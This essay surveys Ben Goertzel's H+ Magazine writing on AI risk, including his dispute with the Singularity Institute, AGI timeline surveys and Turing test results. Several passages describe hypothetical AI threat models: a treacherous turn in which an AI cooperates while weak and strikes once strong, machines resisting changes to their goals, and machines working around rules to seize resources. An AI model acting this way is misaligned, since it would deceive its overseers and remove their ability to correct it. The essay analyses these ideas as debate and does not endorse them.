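# Ben Goertzel's writing on AI risk and the Singularity in H+ Magazine

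## Goertzel, H+ Magazine and what he published there

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". From 2008 he wrote on and off for H+ Magazine, an online magazine about technologies that might change what human beings are, and he edited it for part of that time. His main work there, from 2010 to 2012, consists of surveys of other AI researchers, essays, and a long run of interviews. Much of it concerns whether people will survive if somebody builds a machine more intelligent than they are. Goertzel expected such machines within decades and was hopeful about them. His main opponents worked at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

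Four terms recur in this writing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software that can learn and reason across the whole range of tasks humans can do, unlike software built for one task such as chess. The Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes the human level and change becomes too fast and too deep to foresee. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the desire for new capacities is as old as the species.

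Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, the organization behind H+ Magazine, and did much to make existential risk a subject of study. Enthusiasm and alarm about AI developed in the same small circle, often in the same people. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) agreed with Bostrom that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. He disagreed with the Institute about how likely that was and what AGI researchers should do in the meantime.

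### A builder of AGI with ties to the Singularity Institute

Goertzel was trying to build an AGI. He took a doctorate in mathematics, taught for eight years at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and then left for the software industry. According to his curriculum vitae, his first company, Webmind, had more than 80 scientists and engineers, and he helped it raise 21 million dollars. Webmind failed in 2001. He then ran two small firms, Novamente (AI) and Biomind (AI for biological data), which did consulting for companies and government agencies and put their profits back into research.

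His main project, OpenCog, is an open-source attempt at AGI that combines several AI methods in one system with explicit goals. In *Transhumanisten Interview*, Goertzel (2011) told a Danish website that the OpenCog roadmap aimed at full human-level AGI by 2023 if funding rose steadily. He estimated that the field still needed some large-scale software engineering and solutions to a dozen or so problems the size of a computer science PhD thesis, perhaps 50 to 100 person-years of work in all. He also wanted a "Sputnik of AI", a demonstration impressive enough to attract money and attention. When he wrote about risk, he knew from daily practice what AGI software could and could not yet do, unlike most people writing about its dangers. He also had good reason to want sponsors who were not afraid of AGI.

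The AGI conferences were his other contribution to the field. He chaired a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference followed in Memphis in March 2008. The conference then ran every year, and by 2012 it had been held in Washington, Lugano, Mountain View (on Google's campus) and Oxford. Mainstream AI researchers at the time mostly avoided talking about human-level machines, so the conferences brought together the minority who were working on them.

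The members of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, elect its board. Goertzel said that he ran for the board mainly to build ties between transhumanists and AI researchers, and that he became chair when other board members suggested it. He was chair by October 2010. The following June, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) also listed him as head of both companies, leader of OpenCog, chief technology officer of a biopharmaceutical firm, research professor at Xiamen University in China, and adviser to the Singularity Institute.

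That last entry may surprise readers who know Goertzel as a critic of the Institute, but his connection with it was an old one. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote a long paper on the structure of general intelligence for a volume Goertzel was editing with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, which built on code from Novamente, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the Institute.

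Accounts differ on how much responsibility the title carried. *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, describes him as responsible for the direction of the Institute's research division. Goertzel says he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog and that other people always ran the rest. His account is more credible because it is more specific and gives him a smaller role. His relationship with the Institute cooled after Tyler Emerson handed its leadership to Michael Vassar. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title.

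Goertzel did not leave the Institute altogether. In October 2010, in the same post that attacked its central claim, he described himself as still an Advisor, said this was "going great", and said he enjoyed working with Vassar, who sat on the Humanity+ board under him. He had also spoken at the Singularity Summits, the Institute's public conferences. The New Atlantis (2009) covered one of these talks, in which he recalled giving a 2006 lecture called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and joked that he now had seven years left. A later biography from the Brain Preservation Foundation still lists him as an advisor after the Institute became MIRI.

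He criticised the Institute as a colleague, and he knew its arguments from years of conversation as well as from print. He said he had "at least skimmed" everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so his reading was wide but perhaps not always close.

### The magazine

Humanity+ launched the magazine in October 2008, around the time the organization took that name. The editor was R. U. Sirius (Ken Goffman's pen name), who had co-founded the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000. According to KurzweilAI's *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008), it would be a web-based quarterly aimed at "college-aged and young professionals", and its publisher, James Clement, hoped for a print version by the second or third issue. Boing Boing (2008) pointed readers to a free PDF and listed subjects including longer life, enhancement of body and brain, and a singularity brought on by AI.

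From early on, H+ Magazine planned to cover developments that "both promise and threaten" to alter people's lives, according to its statement of purpose, which Madera (2009) reproduced. In practice, it focused more on gadgets and longevity than on catastrophe. The contents page of the first issue (H+ Magazine, 2008) lists pieces on a headset that reads brain signals, open-source robots, an artificial hippocampus and an engineering approach to ageing.

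Outsiders were amused or irritated by the magazine. In *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, a post on a blog critical of human genetic engineering, Shanks (2008) complained that the oversized PDF was hard to read on a screen and hard to print. He said it contained mostly interviews, with "a smattering of science". Big Think (2009) was friendlier, calling the magazine the voice of the singularity and comparing it to a cross between *Wired* and the New Age magazines at a supermarket checkout.

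A company called Betterhumans took over as publisher with the second issue. In a promotional announcement carried by Nanowerk, it claimed more than 400,000 downloads of the first issue, which is not a count of readers. Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)*, a history on a wiki for archivists, lists five issues through winter 2009, one of which was also sold in print. In 2010 the magazine stopped publishing issues and became a website.

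The magazine stopped publishing on 1 June 2010 and returned on 20 July with Humanity+ as publisher again. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) reported that the new site would open with an interview with Yudkowsky, so the magazine gave the Institute's best-known thinker a platform before Goertzel's dispute with the Institute became public that autumn. The same report said Sirius would stay on as editor, although by other accounts his editorship had ended in May. Anarchivism lists Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Goertzel and Peter Rothman as later chief editors.

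It is unclear exactly when Goertzel edited the magazine. He spoke of "co-editing" it in March 2011, and the scientist Cliff Joslyn (2012), in *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain*, called him its editor the following January. During the relevant years, then, Goertzel chaired the organisation that published the magazine, helped to edit it and wrote a good part of it himself. Nobody refereed these pieces, and they had no more outside scrutiny than a blog post would.

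The Internet Archive has scans of the five early issues, but these predate Goertzel's main writing on risk. Readers have to find that writing in the book that collects the interviews and in reprints, several of which are on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank.

### Surveys, essays and interviews

In his curriculum vitae, Goertzel says he has written "dozens of articles" for H+ Magazine and similar outlets since 2006. The ones relevant to AI risk fall into three groups.

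Two surveys, from 2010 and 2011, report when people attending the AGI conferences expected human-level AI. Most of the essays date from 2011. Goertzel wrote one of them, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, with the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, and the magazine published it on 7 March 2011. It defends I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway rise in intelligence. Loosemore and Goertzel republished the essay as a chapter in a scholarly volume, with a reply by Peter Bishop. Another essay proposes an "AI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman system that would police dangerous technology for a limited time.

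Goertzel also wrote about subjects other than AI. In the autumn of 2010 he wrote an article about the psychologist Daryl Bem's experiments, which seemed to show that people can sense future events, and called the results exciting. When statisticians objected that a stricter test removed most of the effect, he replied on his blog that they had found no real fault in the work. Most psychologists have since sided with the critics. The episode has no bearing on whether his arguments about AI are sound, but it shows how ready he and the magazine were to consider unorthodox claims.

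The interviews make up the largest part of the work, and Goertzel collected 26 of them in *Between Ape and Artilect*, which Humanity+ again published through its own press. The book has a copyright date of 2013, but Goertzel dates it 2014 in *Books*, the list on his website, and 33rd Square's *Between Ape and Artilect* (2014) announced it as new that March.

In the introduction to *Between Ape and Artilect*, Goertzel (2014) says that in late 2010 he decided to formalize some of his ongoing conversations with researchers. He emailed each person a list of questions, replied to the answers, continued for several rounds, and then edited the exchange into one continuous conversation. Most of this took place in late 2010 and early 2011, though some continued into 2012. Between half and two thirds of the chapters deal with AGI in some way. The rest cover life extension, nanotechnology, surveillance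 and transhumanist religion.

Goertzel prefers to call most of the pieces "dialogues" because he includes so many of his own opinions. He says he does this because he likes to talk too much and, unlike most reporters, has expertise in the research under discussion. A typical example is his conversation with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, reprinted that April in *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (Goertzel, 2011). Goertzel suggests teaching human values to machines by example, which Omohundro thinks is a good idea. Soon afterwards, Omohundro compares choosing the goals of the first intelligent machines to choosing a constitution for a country. Goertzel answers that in China and the former Soviet Union the written rules differed greatly from what happened, so good rules inside an AGI might still go wrong in a bad culture. Omohundro totally agrees.

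Exchanges like this are excellent evidence of what Goertzel believed but weaker evidence of what his guests believed, because polite guests often agree with a view the host has just stated, and Goertzel did the final edit.

Goertzel left the text of the dialogues as it had appeared in the magazine, apart from formatting, even where he thought the science was already dated. He revised only the introductory passages, updating the details of people's careers to January 2013. The dialogues can therefore be read as a reliable record of what the participants argued from 2010 to 2012.

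Six of the people in the book speak at length about danger or about ethics in machines:

- Michael Anissimov worked for the Singularity Institute and put its case. Readers on LessWrong, the forum where many of the Institute's supporters wrote, went through the conversation in a thread called *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* and found fault with both men.
- Luke Muehlhauser was the Institute's executive director. His is the longest chapter, at about forty pages, and it began as his project rather than Goertzel's: Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, open with a message from Muehlhauser, dated 13 January 2012, as part of his own series of interviews on AGI.
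- Steve Omohundro, a physicist by training and a former professor of computer science, had argued in a paper on "basic AI drives" that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources.
- Wendell Wallach, co-author of the book *Moral Machines*, studied how to give computers the capacity for moral decisions. Moral Machines' *Wallach in H+ Magazine* (2011) quotes Goertzel asking him whether a program as smart as a human would have to be conscious. Wallach, who had meditated for 43 years, admitted to "a touch of the mystic" on that subject.
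- Paul Werbos did early work on backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. His chapter has the title "Will Humanity Survive?"
- Hugo de Garis built artificial brains and predicted an "Artilect War", a conflict over whether humanity should create godlike machines. "Artilect", short for artificial intellect, is his word, and Goertzel borrowed it for the title of the book. De Garis appears three times, once as the interviewer with Goertzel answering.

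Yudkowsky is not among the 26. In the book, the case for the Institute rests with Anissimov and Muehlhauser.

Throughout these years Goertzel also kept a personal blog, *The Multiverse According to Ben*. He would publish an article in the magazine and answer its critics on the blog a few weeks later, as he did with his article on the Bem experiments. The post that gave the Institute's view its nickname, the "Scary Idea", appeared on the blog on 29 October 2010. It was not part of the interview series, but Goertzel kept returning to the quarrel it started in his magazine pieces over the next two years. After 2012 he continued the argument about AI risk elsewhere, notably in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long reply in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* to books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He started his Substack newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, much later.

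## The Singularity Institute's warning and Goertzel's answer

Researchers at the Singularity Institute believed that building an advanced AGI without first working out how to make it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel called this the "Scary Idea" in a 2010 post. He could not find the full argument for it in one place because its parts were scattered across blog posts, talks and mailing lists. Some of the best statements of those parts came after his post.

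### The case for working out safety first

The case begins with the claim that intelligence does not make a machine care about people. Muehlhauser treated intelligence as skill at getting what one wants, which leaves open what one wants. Bostrom called this independence of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued over it at length in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. Muehlhauser's example was a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. Such a machine would be very good at solving it "by whatever means necessary". It would have no reason to leave people any electricity, even though it would not be hostile to them.

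Muehlhauser also accepted Omohundro's argument about basic drives, and thought a machine would have reason to stop anyone from changing its goals. Its programmers could forbid some of this behavior with fixed rules, but he expected a superhuman system to find ways around the rules because they would keep it from its goal.

Giving a machine human goals is difficult. Muehlhauser called what humans want "complex and fragile", and said that people are still confused about what it is. "Fragile" here means that a powerful enough machine, given a list of human values with one item missing, could produce a world nobody would want. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a series of examples of how goals can go wrong, several of which Goertzel quotes in his 2015 review. A machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into a permanent grin. If it is forbidden to touch their facial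 muscles, it may stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

Programmers normally find such mistakes by running the software and then fix them, but the Institute doubted that anyone would get the chance. One LessWrong reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel thought the whole argument was simple and direct. In that reader's summary, an AI that improves itself soon becomes overwhelmingly powerful, its goals are then permanently fixed, and there is little chance that they include everything people value.

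An AI's good behaviour beforehand would not prove much. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes a related point that does not depend on deceit. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that anyone watching early humans would have seen them eating just what kept them healthy. Their sweet tooth did serious harm only when they became clever enough to make as much tasty food as they wanted.

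So safety has to come first, and the builders have to care about it. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The builders would need to be far more concerned about safety than anyone he saw in the field.

### Nobody builds a random mind

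Goertzel had a personal reason to answer. Commenters on his blog had been telling him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, and one compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. In his essay, which IEET also published, he wrote that he had seen no clear argument for the Scary Idea and would have to construct one. He came up with four premises:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
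- Human value is fragile as well as complex, so a roughly human-like value system may not be good enough.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

He allowed that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises. He found the first "reasonably plausible" and doubted the other three.

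Goertzel's better answer to the first premise is that it does not matter. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Institute spoke to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As Goertzel later told Muehlhauser, she said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the odds against a random mind being friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care and bring it into society. Salamon then fell back, he says, on arguing that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. This is Goertzel's paraphrase, and Muehlhauser sympathised with him provided he remembered it correctly.

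The reply refutes the argument from numbers. If engineers choose and train a mind, the share of friendly minds among all possible minds is little help in predicting what they will get. But the result may still differ from what they meant to build. Evolution did not pick human minds at random either, and people still ended up with the tastes that Soares describes.

Muehlhauser's argument did not depend on minds being random. Goertzel had said he felt that the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that he did not know what that meant. The goal was stupid by human standards, he said, but the machine would judge it by its own, and he saw no reason why it would adopt a different goal. Goertzel then made a firmer argument, that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real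 system probably runs partly on processes that no stated goal governs, and these could move it away from some goals and toward others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal.

In April 2012 he turned the idea into a rival "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in practice a given level of intelligence goes with some goals far more often than with others. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence valuing only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one valuing human welfare. Goertzel thought contact with the real world would soon subvert such an idiotic goal. A reader objected that people already devote their lives to pi and build custom supercomputers to calculate it. Another reader of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claims we can infer something about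 a system's goals from its great intelligence.

Goertzel did not meet that burden in the dialogue. Drift is a reason to expect goals to change, but not to expect that people would like the new ones.

Goertzel did better against the claim that most kinds of machines would seek resources and protect themselves. Bostrom had said that such aims would help with a "wide range" of goals. Goertzel called the wording weaselly, and in 2015 he asked whether it meant 90 per cent of goals or a hundredth of one per cent. He also thought the argument assumed that something like natural selection would shape the machines. Muehlhauser answered that planning alone was enough to produce these aims, which is a good reply to the objection about natural selection but doesn't clarify what "wide range" means.

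Muehlhauser proposed replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", the ability to make the world fit one's preferences. Goertzel compared this to a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power". Muehlhauser ended his side of the exchange on 1 May, and neither man had persuaded the other.

Goertzel still makes the same complaint. In a newsletter reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that Yudkowsky's main mistake was to treat intelligence as pure optimization, cut off from bodies, experience and society. When Liron Shapira asked him about the orthogonality thesis in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading", though he granted that it is probably true in its weakest form. He again dismissed random minds as irrelevant, saying that a random child might not love him but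 that he had raised his own.

Goertzel's view has changed on one point. He told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous argument that an AGI which starts out compassionate, with the right architecture, will probably stay that way. He had also tried to show that an AGI which starts out nasty would become kind, but could not come up with even a just-so story. If an AGI tends to keep the character it starts with, nobody can count on the Cosmos to correct a bad goal, and a great deal depends on the AGI's initial goals, as the Institute had been telling him for years.

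### Two meanings of "fragile"

Goertzel addressed the second premise in a few lines of the 2010 essay. He wrote that human value has changed throughout history, takes many forms at once, and will probably keep evolving alongside AGI. He therefore thought human value was fairly robust.

Goertzel's answer misses the Institute's point. Human values have survived a lot of history, but always in human brains, where hunger, affection and boredom are innate. A machine has only what its makers put in or manage to teach it. The variety of human moral codes does not show that a machine with an incomplete copy of one would be harmless.

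In his April 2011 H+ Magazine dialogue with Goertzel, "Mitigating the Risks of Artificial Superintelligence", Anissimov described humans as among the stupidest species that could have started a civilisation. Goertzel also thinks human intelligence is far below the maximum possible. Anissimov also asked whether you would "rather your AI be based on Hitler or Gandhi". A LessWrong reader thought this understated the danger, because an AI that behaved like Hitler would at least be recognisably human, and most possible failures would be far stranger. Readers also noted that Anissimov had challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design a working AI Nanny. Goertzel answered that building a Nanny would require less understanding than building an AI whose goals stay fixed while it rewrites itself.

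By 2015 Goertzel had moved somewhat closer to the Institute's view on fragility. He accepted Yudkowsky's phrase "value is fragile", in the sense that short summaries of human values carry their usual meaning only within human culture. But he now thought the problem applied mainly to machines that are given an explicit goal and maximise it. He thought a machine that learned its values by dealing with people might avoid the problem, though it could still learn the wrong lessons.

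He has stayed close to that view. In Big Think's *The biggest A.I. risks*, an undated video, he says that nobody can guarantee a superintelligent AI will do what people want, and that his best guess is to raise a young AGI with compassion, much as people raise children. Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was there from the start. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it is inborn. He said an AGI's makers would have to supply the equivalent by building a system that tries to understand itself and others and has compassion among its top-level goals. He considered this about as hard as other major feats of engineering. But this step, which no parent has had to perform, is what the Institute calls the Friendly AI problem.

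### What a proof could prove

Goertzel's objections to "provably" safe AGI vary in quality. A proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, and he asked who would decide that these were reasonable. He also suggested that physicists might revise the laws of physics and make the proof irrelevant, or that aliens might be waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333. Objections like these would apply equally to any proof about a bridge, yet engineers still calculate loads.

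He had two more serious objections. The first was that safety has no mathematical definition. Somebody might prove that a system will always pursue goal G without knowing how to write "treat people well" as G. Yudkowsky had suggested Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a method in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel called it a great science-fiction notion and "incredibly infeasible". He argued that people mostly grasp human values through habit, empathy and memory, so a machine would learn them best by interacting with people, a process that offers no guarantees.

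The second was that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals through repeated rewriting. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

Yudkowsky would have agreed with much of the first objection, since the complexity of value was his own theme. Both sides thought that nobody could yet write down what people want, and the Institute concluded that nobody should build a superhuman AGI until somebody could. Goertzel objected that this might never happen, and that people would meanwhile die of diseases that AGI could cure. He replied to the Holocaust comparison that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma".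 He also suspected that unaided human minds could not manage the other dangerous technologies already on their way.

In 2015 Goertzel tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI free to rewrite itself would probably abandon its original friendly goals, and he wanted people to stop asking how to guarantee that it wouldn't. A decade later he spent a good deal of time on the mathematics of that question, working on the kind of proof he had once thought unlikely. He told Shapira he was now convinced that a system above a certain level of ability can, with high probability, keep beneficial goals, because it has the resources to simulate a change to itself before making it.

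He could not show the same for a system of barely human intelligence. He said MIRI's researchers had reached a similar conclusion, that the theory works well for machines with nearly unlimited computing power but supports few conclusions about ones that people could build soon. This gap matters because Goertzel considers the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

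### Learning from early machines

Goertzel's alternative to proof was ordinary science. In the 2010 essay, he proposed building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and working toward a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on, pause or build an AI Nanny. He believed most AI researchers would find this sensible. The Institute worried that one of the early systems might get out of control before anyone had learned enough. How likely that is depends on the speed of takeoff, and Goertzel thought it very unlikely until some system had plainly matched a highly intelligent human.

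The treacherous turn is a harder problem for him, because it would make experiments misleading even if progress were slow. In 2015 he wrote that nobody could rule it out, that there was no reason to think it especially likely, and that researchers could look for it in systems below the human level. Such tests are possible and a positive result would be valuable, but a negative result would be less conclusive, since a system might behave well only because it was too weak to gain anything by turning on people.

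Goertzel now has early results from OmegaClaw, his team's software agent, which combines a large language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while it talks to a user. By his account, it sometimes breaks itself, and sometimes misunderstands what the user wants and does "the wrong dumb thing". The team has since made it try out changes on a copy of itself first. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, the team had not yet added the planned compassionate goal system, so the agent had not tested his main idea. He also said that the agent was interesting partly because it was on the internet, and that a similar system isolated from it with limited data would be less so. If the most informative systems are the ones with open access to the world, learning from them safely will get harder as they improve.

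Goertzel said he would have preferred to settle the matter by theory, but he thinks AI develops through a mixture of theory and practice.

### From "possible" to "almost certain"

Goertzel never denied that AGI could wipe out humanity, though he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI (software built for one kind of task) could too. But he rejected the step from possible to highly likely. He pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea.

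After the essay appeared, Anissimov told Goertzel that he would write up a systematic argument for the Scary Idea, but by March 2012 he had not done so. Goertzel said the Institute could repudiate the idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser answered that the idea was commonly held at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. This admission is the clearest result of the dialogue, and it favored Goertzel's side. Muehlhauser planned to write an argument for whatever he still believed after working through it. By the end of the month, a draft summary of the Scary Idea was on LessWrong under the title "Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default".

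In the meantime, Muehlhauser offered a paper he had written with Salamon. Its three main claims were that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI may well follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel found the paper mostly agreeable and a little dull, and he called the third claim "almost obvious".

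This puzzled readers on LessWrong. One asked whether Goertzel was nearly certain his own AI would set off the good kind of explosion, or accepted a significant chance of catastrophe and could not understand why anyone was alarmed.

There is strictly no contradiction, since "could destroy" is a much weaker claim than "almost surely will". But the reader had found a weak spot, because someone who accepts that his work might kill everybody needs a better reason to continue than the absence of proof that it will. Goertzel conceded at the end of the second dialogue that he could not fully justify his confidence in OpenCog. He could argue only that it might plausibly reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He added that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while banning someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot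 of hysteria. That is a fair description of how things work, and the rule is reasonable when a risk falls only on the people who choose to take it, but AGI would put other people at risk too.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* finally gave Goertzel a systematic version of the argument, including a chapter on whether doom was the default outcome. Bostrom was one of the three people Goertzel had cited in 2010. Goertzel thought Bostrom's case was more rigorous than anything from the Institute but no stronger. He summarized the position Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared in six propositions and tended to agree with the first four. He partly agreed with the fifth, that a self-modifying superintelligence would most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He did not accept the sixth, that this would quite likely mean the end of the human race.

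His reasons for stopping there are weak. He suggested that such a machine might go somewhere people cannot detect, and that people can no more predict its behaviour than ants can predict what human settlers will do to their colonies. These points support uncertainty, yet he went on to judge the odds of AGI killing everyone "not that high", in the same review in which he criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for presenting intuitions as near-certainties. He did at least label his own estimate as subjective.

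When Shapira asked in 2026 for his probability of doom, Goertzel said π per cent, because pi is a nice number and nobody has a rational way to work out the real probability. But he thought 0.01 per cent was too optimistic, mainly because of the weapons that countries already have or may soon develop. He said that even an AI less intelligent than people could kill everyone if somebody connected faulty code to a powerful military's systems. In 2010 he had worried more about "nasty humans" with early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. He still worries about them, and now names Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Shapira then asked whether he would turn up an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every AI research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because he expects his own group to get there first.

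## How soon and how fast: the surveys and the intelligence explosion essay

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs and learn from them. Whether they would have time depends on when human-level AI arrives and how quickly it improves afterwards. He published two surveys in H+ Magazine about when it might arrive, and wrote an essay with Richard Loosemore about how quickly it might then improve.

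### Two surveys of people at AGI conferences

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reported the views of 21 people who had attended the AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. Ben Goertzel wrote it with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Eleven of the respondents were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. All but four were doing AI research.

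The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and becoming superhuman. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Nobody expected superhuman AI to come before the other milestones, but the respondents mostly disagreed on the order of the rest. Nine of the 21 thought superhuman AI would never come, according to *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), a blog post critical of the survey.

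Respondents also gave dates for a scenario in which AGI received 100 billion dollars a year in funding (or one billion, in some copies, because of a typing error). Their dates moved by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the field down, because researchers would spend their time chasing it. Goertzel and his colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the people expressing them had the most to gain from the money. But the doubts have not held up well, since the systems that later did best at the Turing test came from OpenAI and Meta, which had spent enormous sums on them.

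The respondents estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put it above 60 per cent in all three cases, but they did not necessarily accept the Scary Idea, because a "negative-to-humanity" outcome need not mean extinction. Most of the 21 respondents thought the risk depended on who built the system. Some were more worried about the AGI itself and others about the people in control of it.

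Two years later, Goertzel and the documentary film-maker James Barrat emailed two questions to people who had registered for the 2011 AGI conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that they received 60 replies from more than 200 registrations. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90 per cent expected it before 2100. About 85 per cent answered "true" to the statement that AGI would be a net positive for humankind.

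That last figure is a very poor measure of risk because respondents could only answer "true" or "false". Someone who gives AGI a four in five chance of curing every disease and a one in five chance of killing everyone could reasonably choose either answer. Many respondents complained about the survey's design. The 2009 question was better because it asked for a probability.

People who go to AGI conferences mostly think AGI is possible and worth building. The surveys are decent evidence that such people disagreed widely, and that a few thought their own field was more likely to do harm than good. Those few were only four out of 21, but they came from a group with every reason to be optimistic. The surveys are not evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. At a 2006 conference of mostly academic AI researchers, 41 per cent of those polled thought computers would need more than 50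 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. Goertzel and colleagues cited this poll and said that their results broadly agreed with it, but the critical blog post correctly pointed out that they did not.

Forecasts in the wider field have since moved closer to the enthusiasts' views. AI Impacts lists a 2023 survey of 1,714 researchers with papers at leading AI venues, which estimated an even chance of human-level AI by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Because the estimate moved 13 years in a single year, none of these dates deserves much weight.

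### What became of the Turing test forecast

In the 1,023 games reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), volunteers exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, volunteers chose it over the real human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

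A machine passed the five-minute test in 2025, after the survey's 10 per cent date and well before its 50 per cent date. That is a respectable result for the forecasters, though one event is not enough to judge whether their probabilities were good.

It may also be the wrong test. When some respondents in 2009 asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because chatbots might find a way to game a five-minute one. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's own instructions more closely and found that only one participant mistook the model for a person. They concluded that claims that a model had passed were premature. But they tested GPT-4, which was already old when they revised the paper in August 2026, so their result is weak evidence about current systems.

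One respondent in 2009 predicted that Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because passing the test would require the machine to hide its mental superiority. Jones and Bergen found something similar, in that judges who picked the human because the witness did not know something "any AI should know" were among the most accurate. A machine can therefore pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence, so the Turing test is a poor marker for the arrival of AGI.

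### What Loosemore and Goertzel meant by an explosion

In January 2011 Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, wrote to a transhumanist mailing list about a workshop he had just attended. He was struck by how confident people were about how fast AI would improve itself, even though they disagreed with one another. He listed seven things that might limit the speed: economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" is a reply to his list.

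Loosemore and Goertzel set one prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, an AGI clever enough to understand its own design. An AGI with only the abilities of a robot butler would not be enough. The explosion starts when an AGI qualified to do AGI research "turns up for work" at a laboratory. The essay does not address how long it might take to build one.

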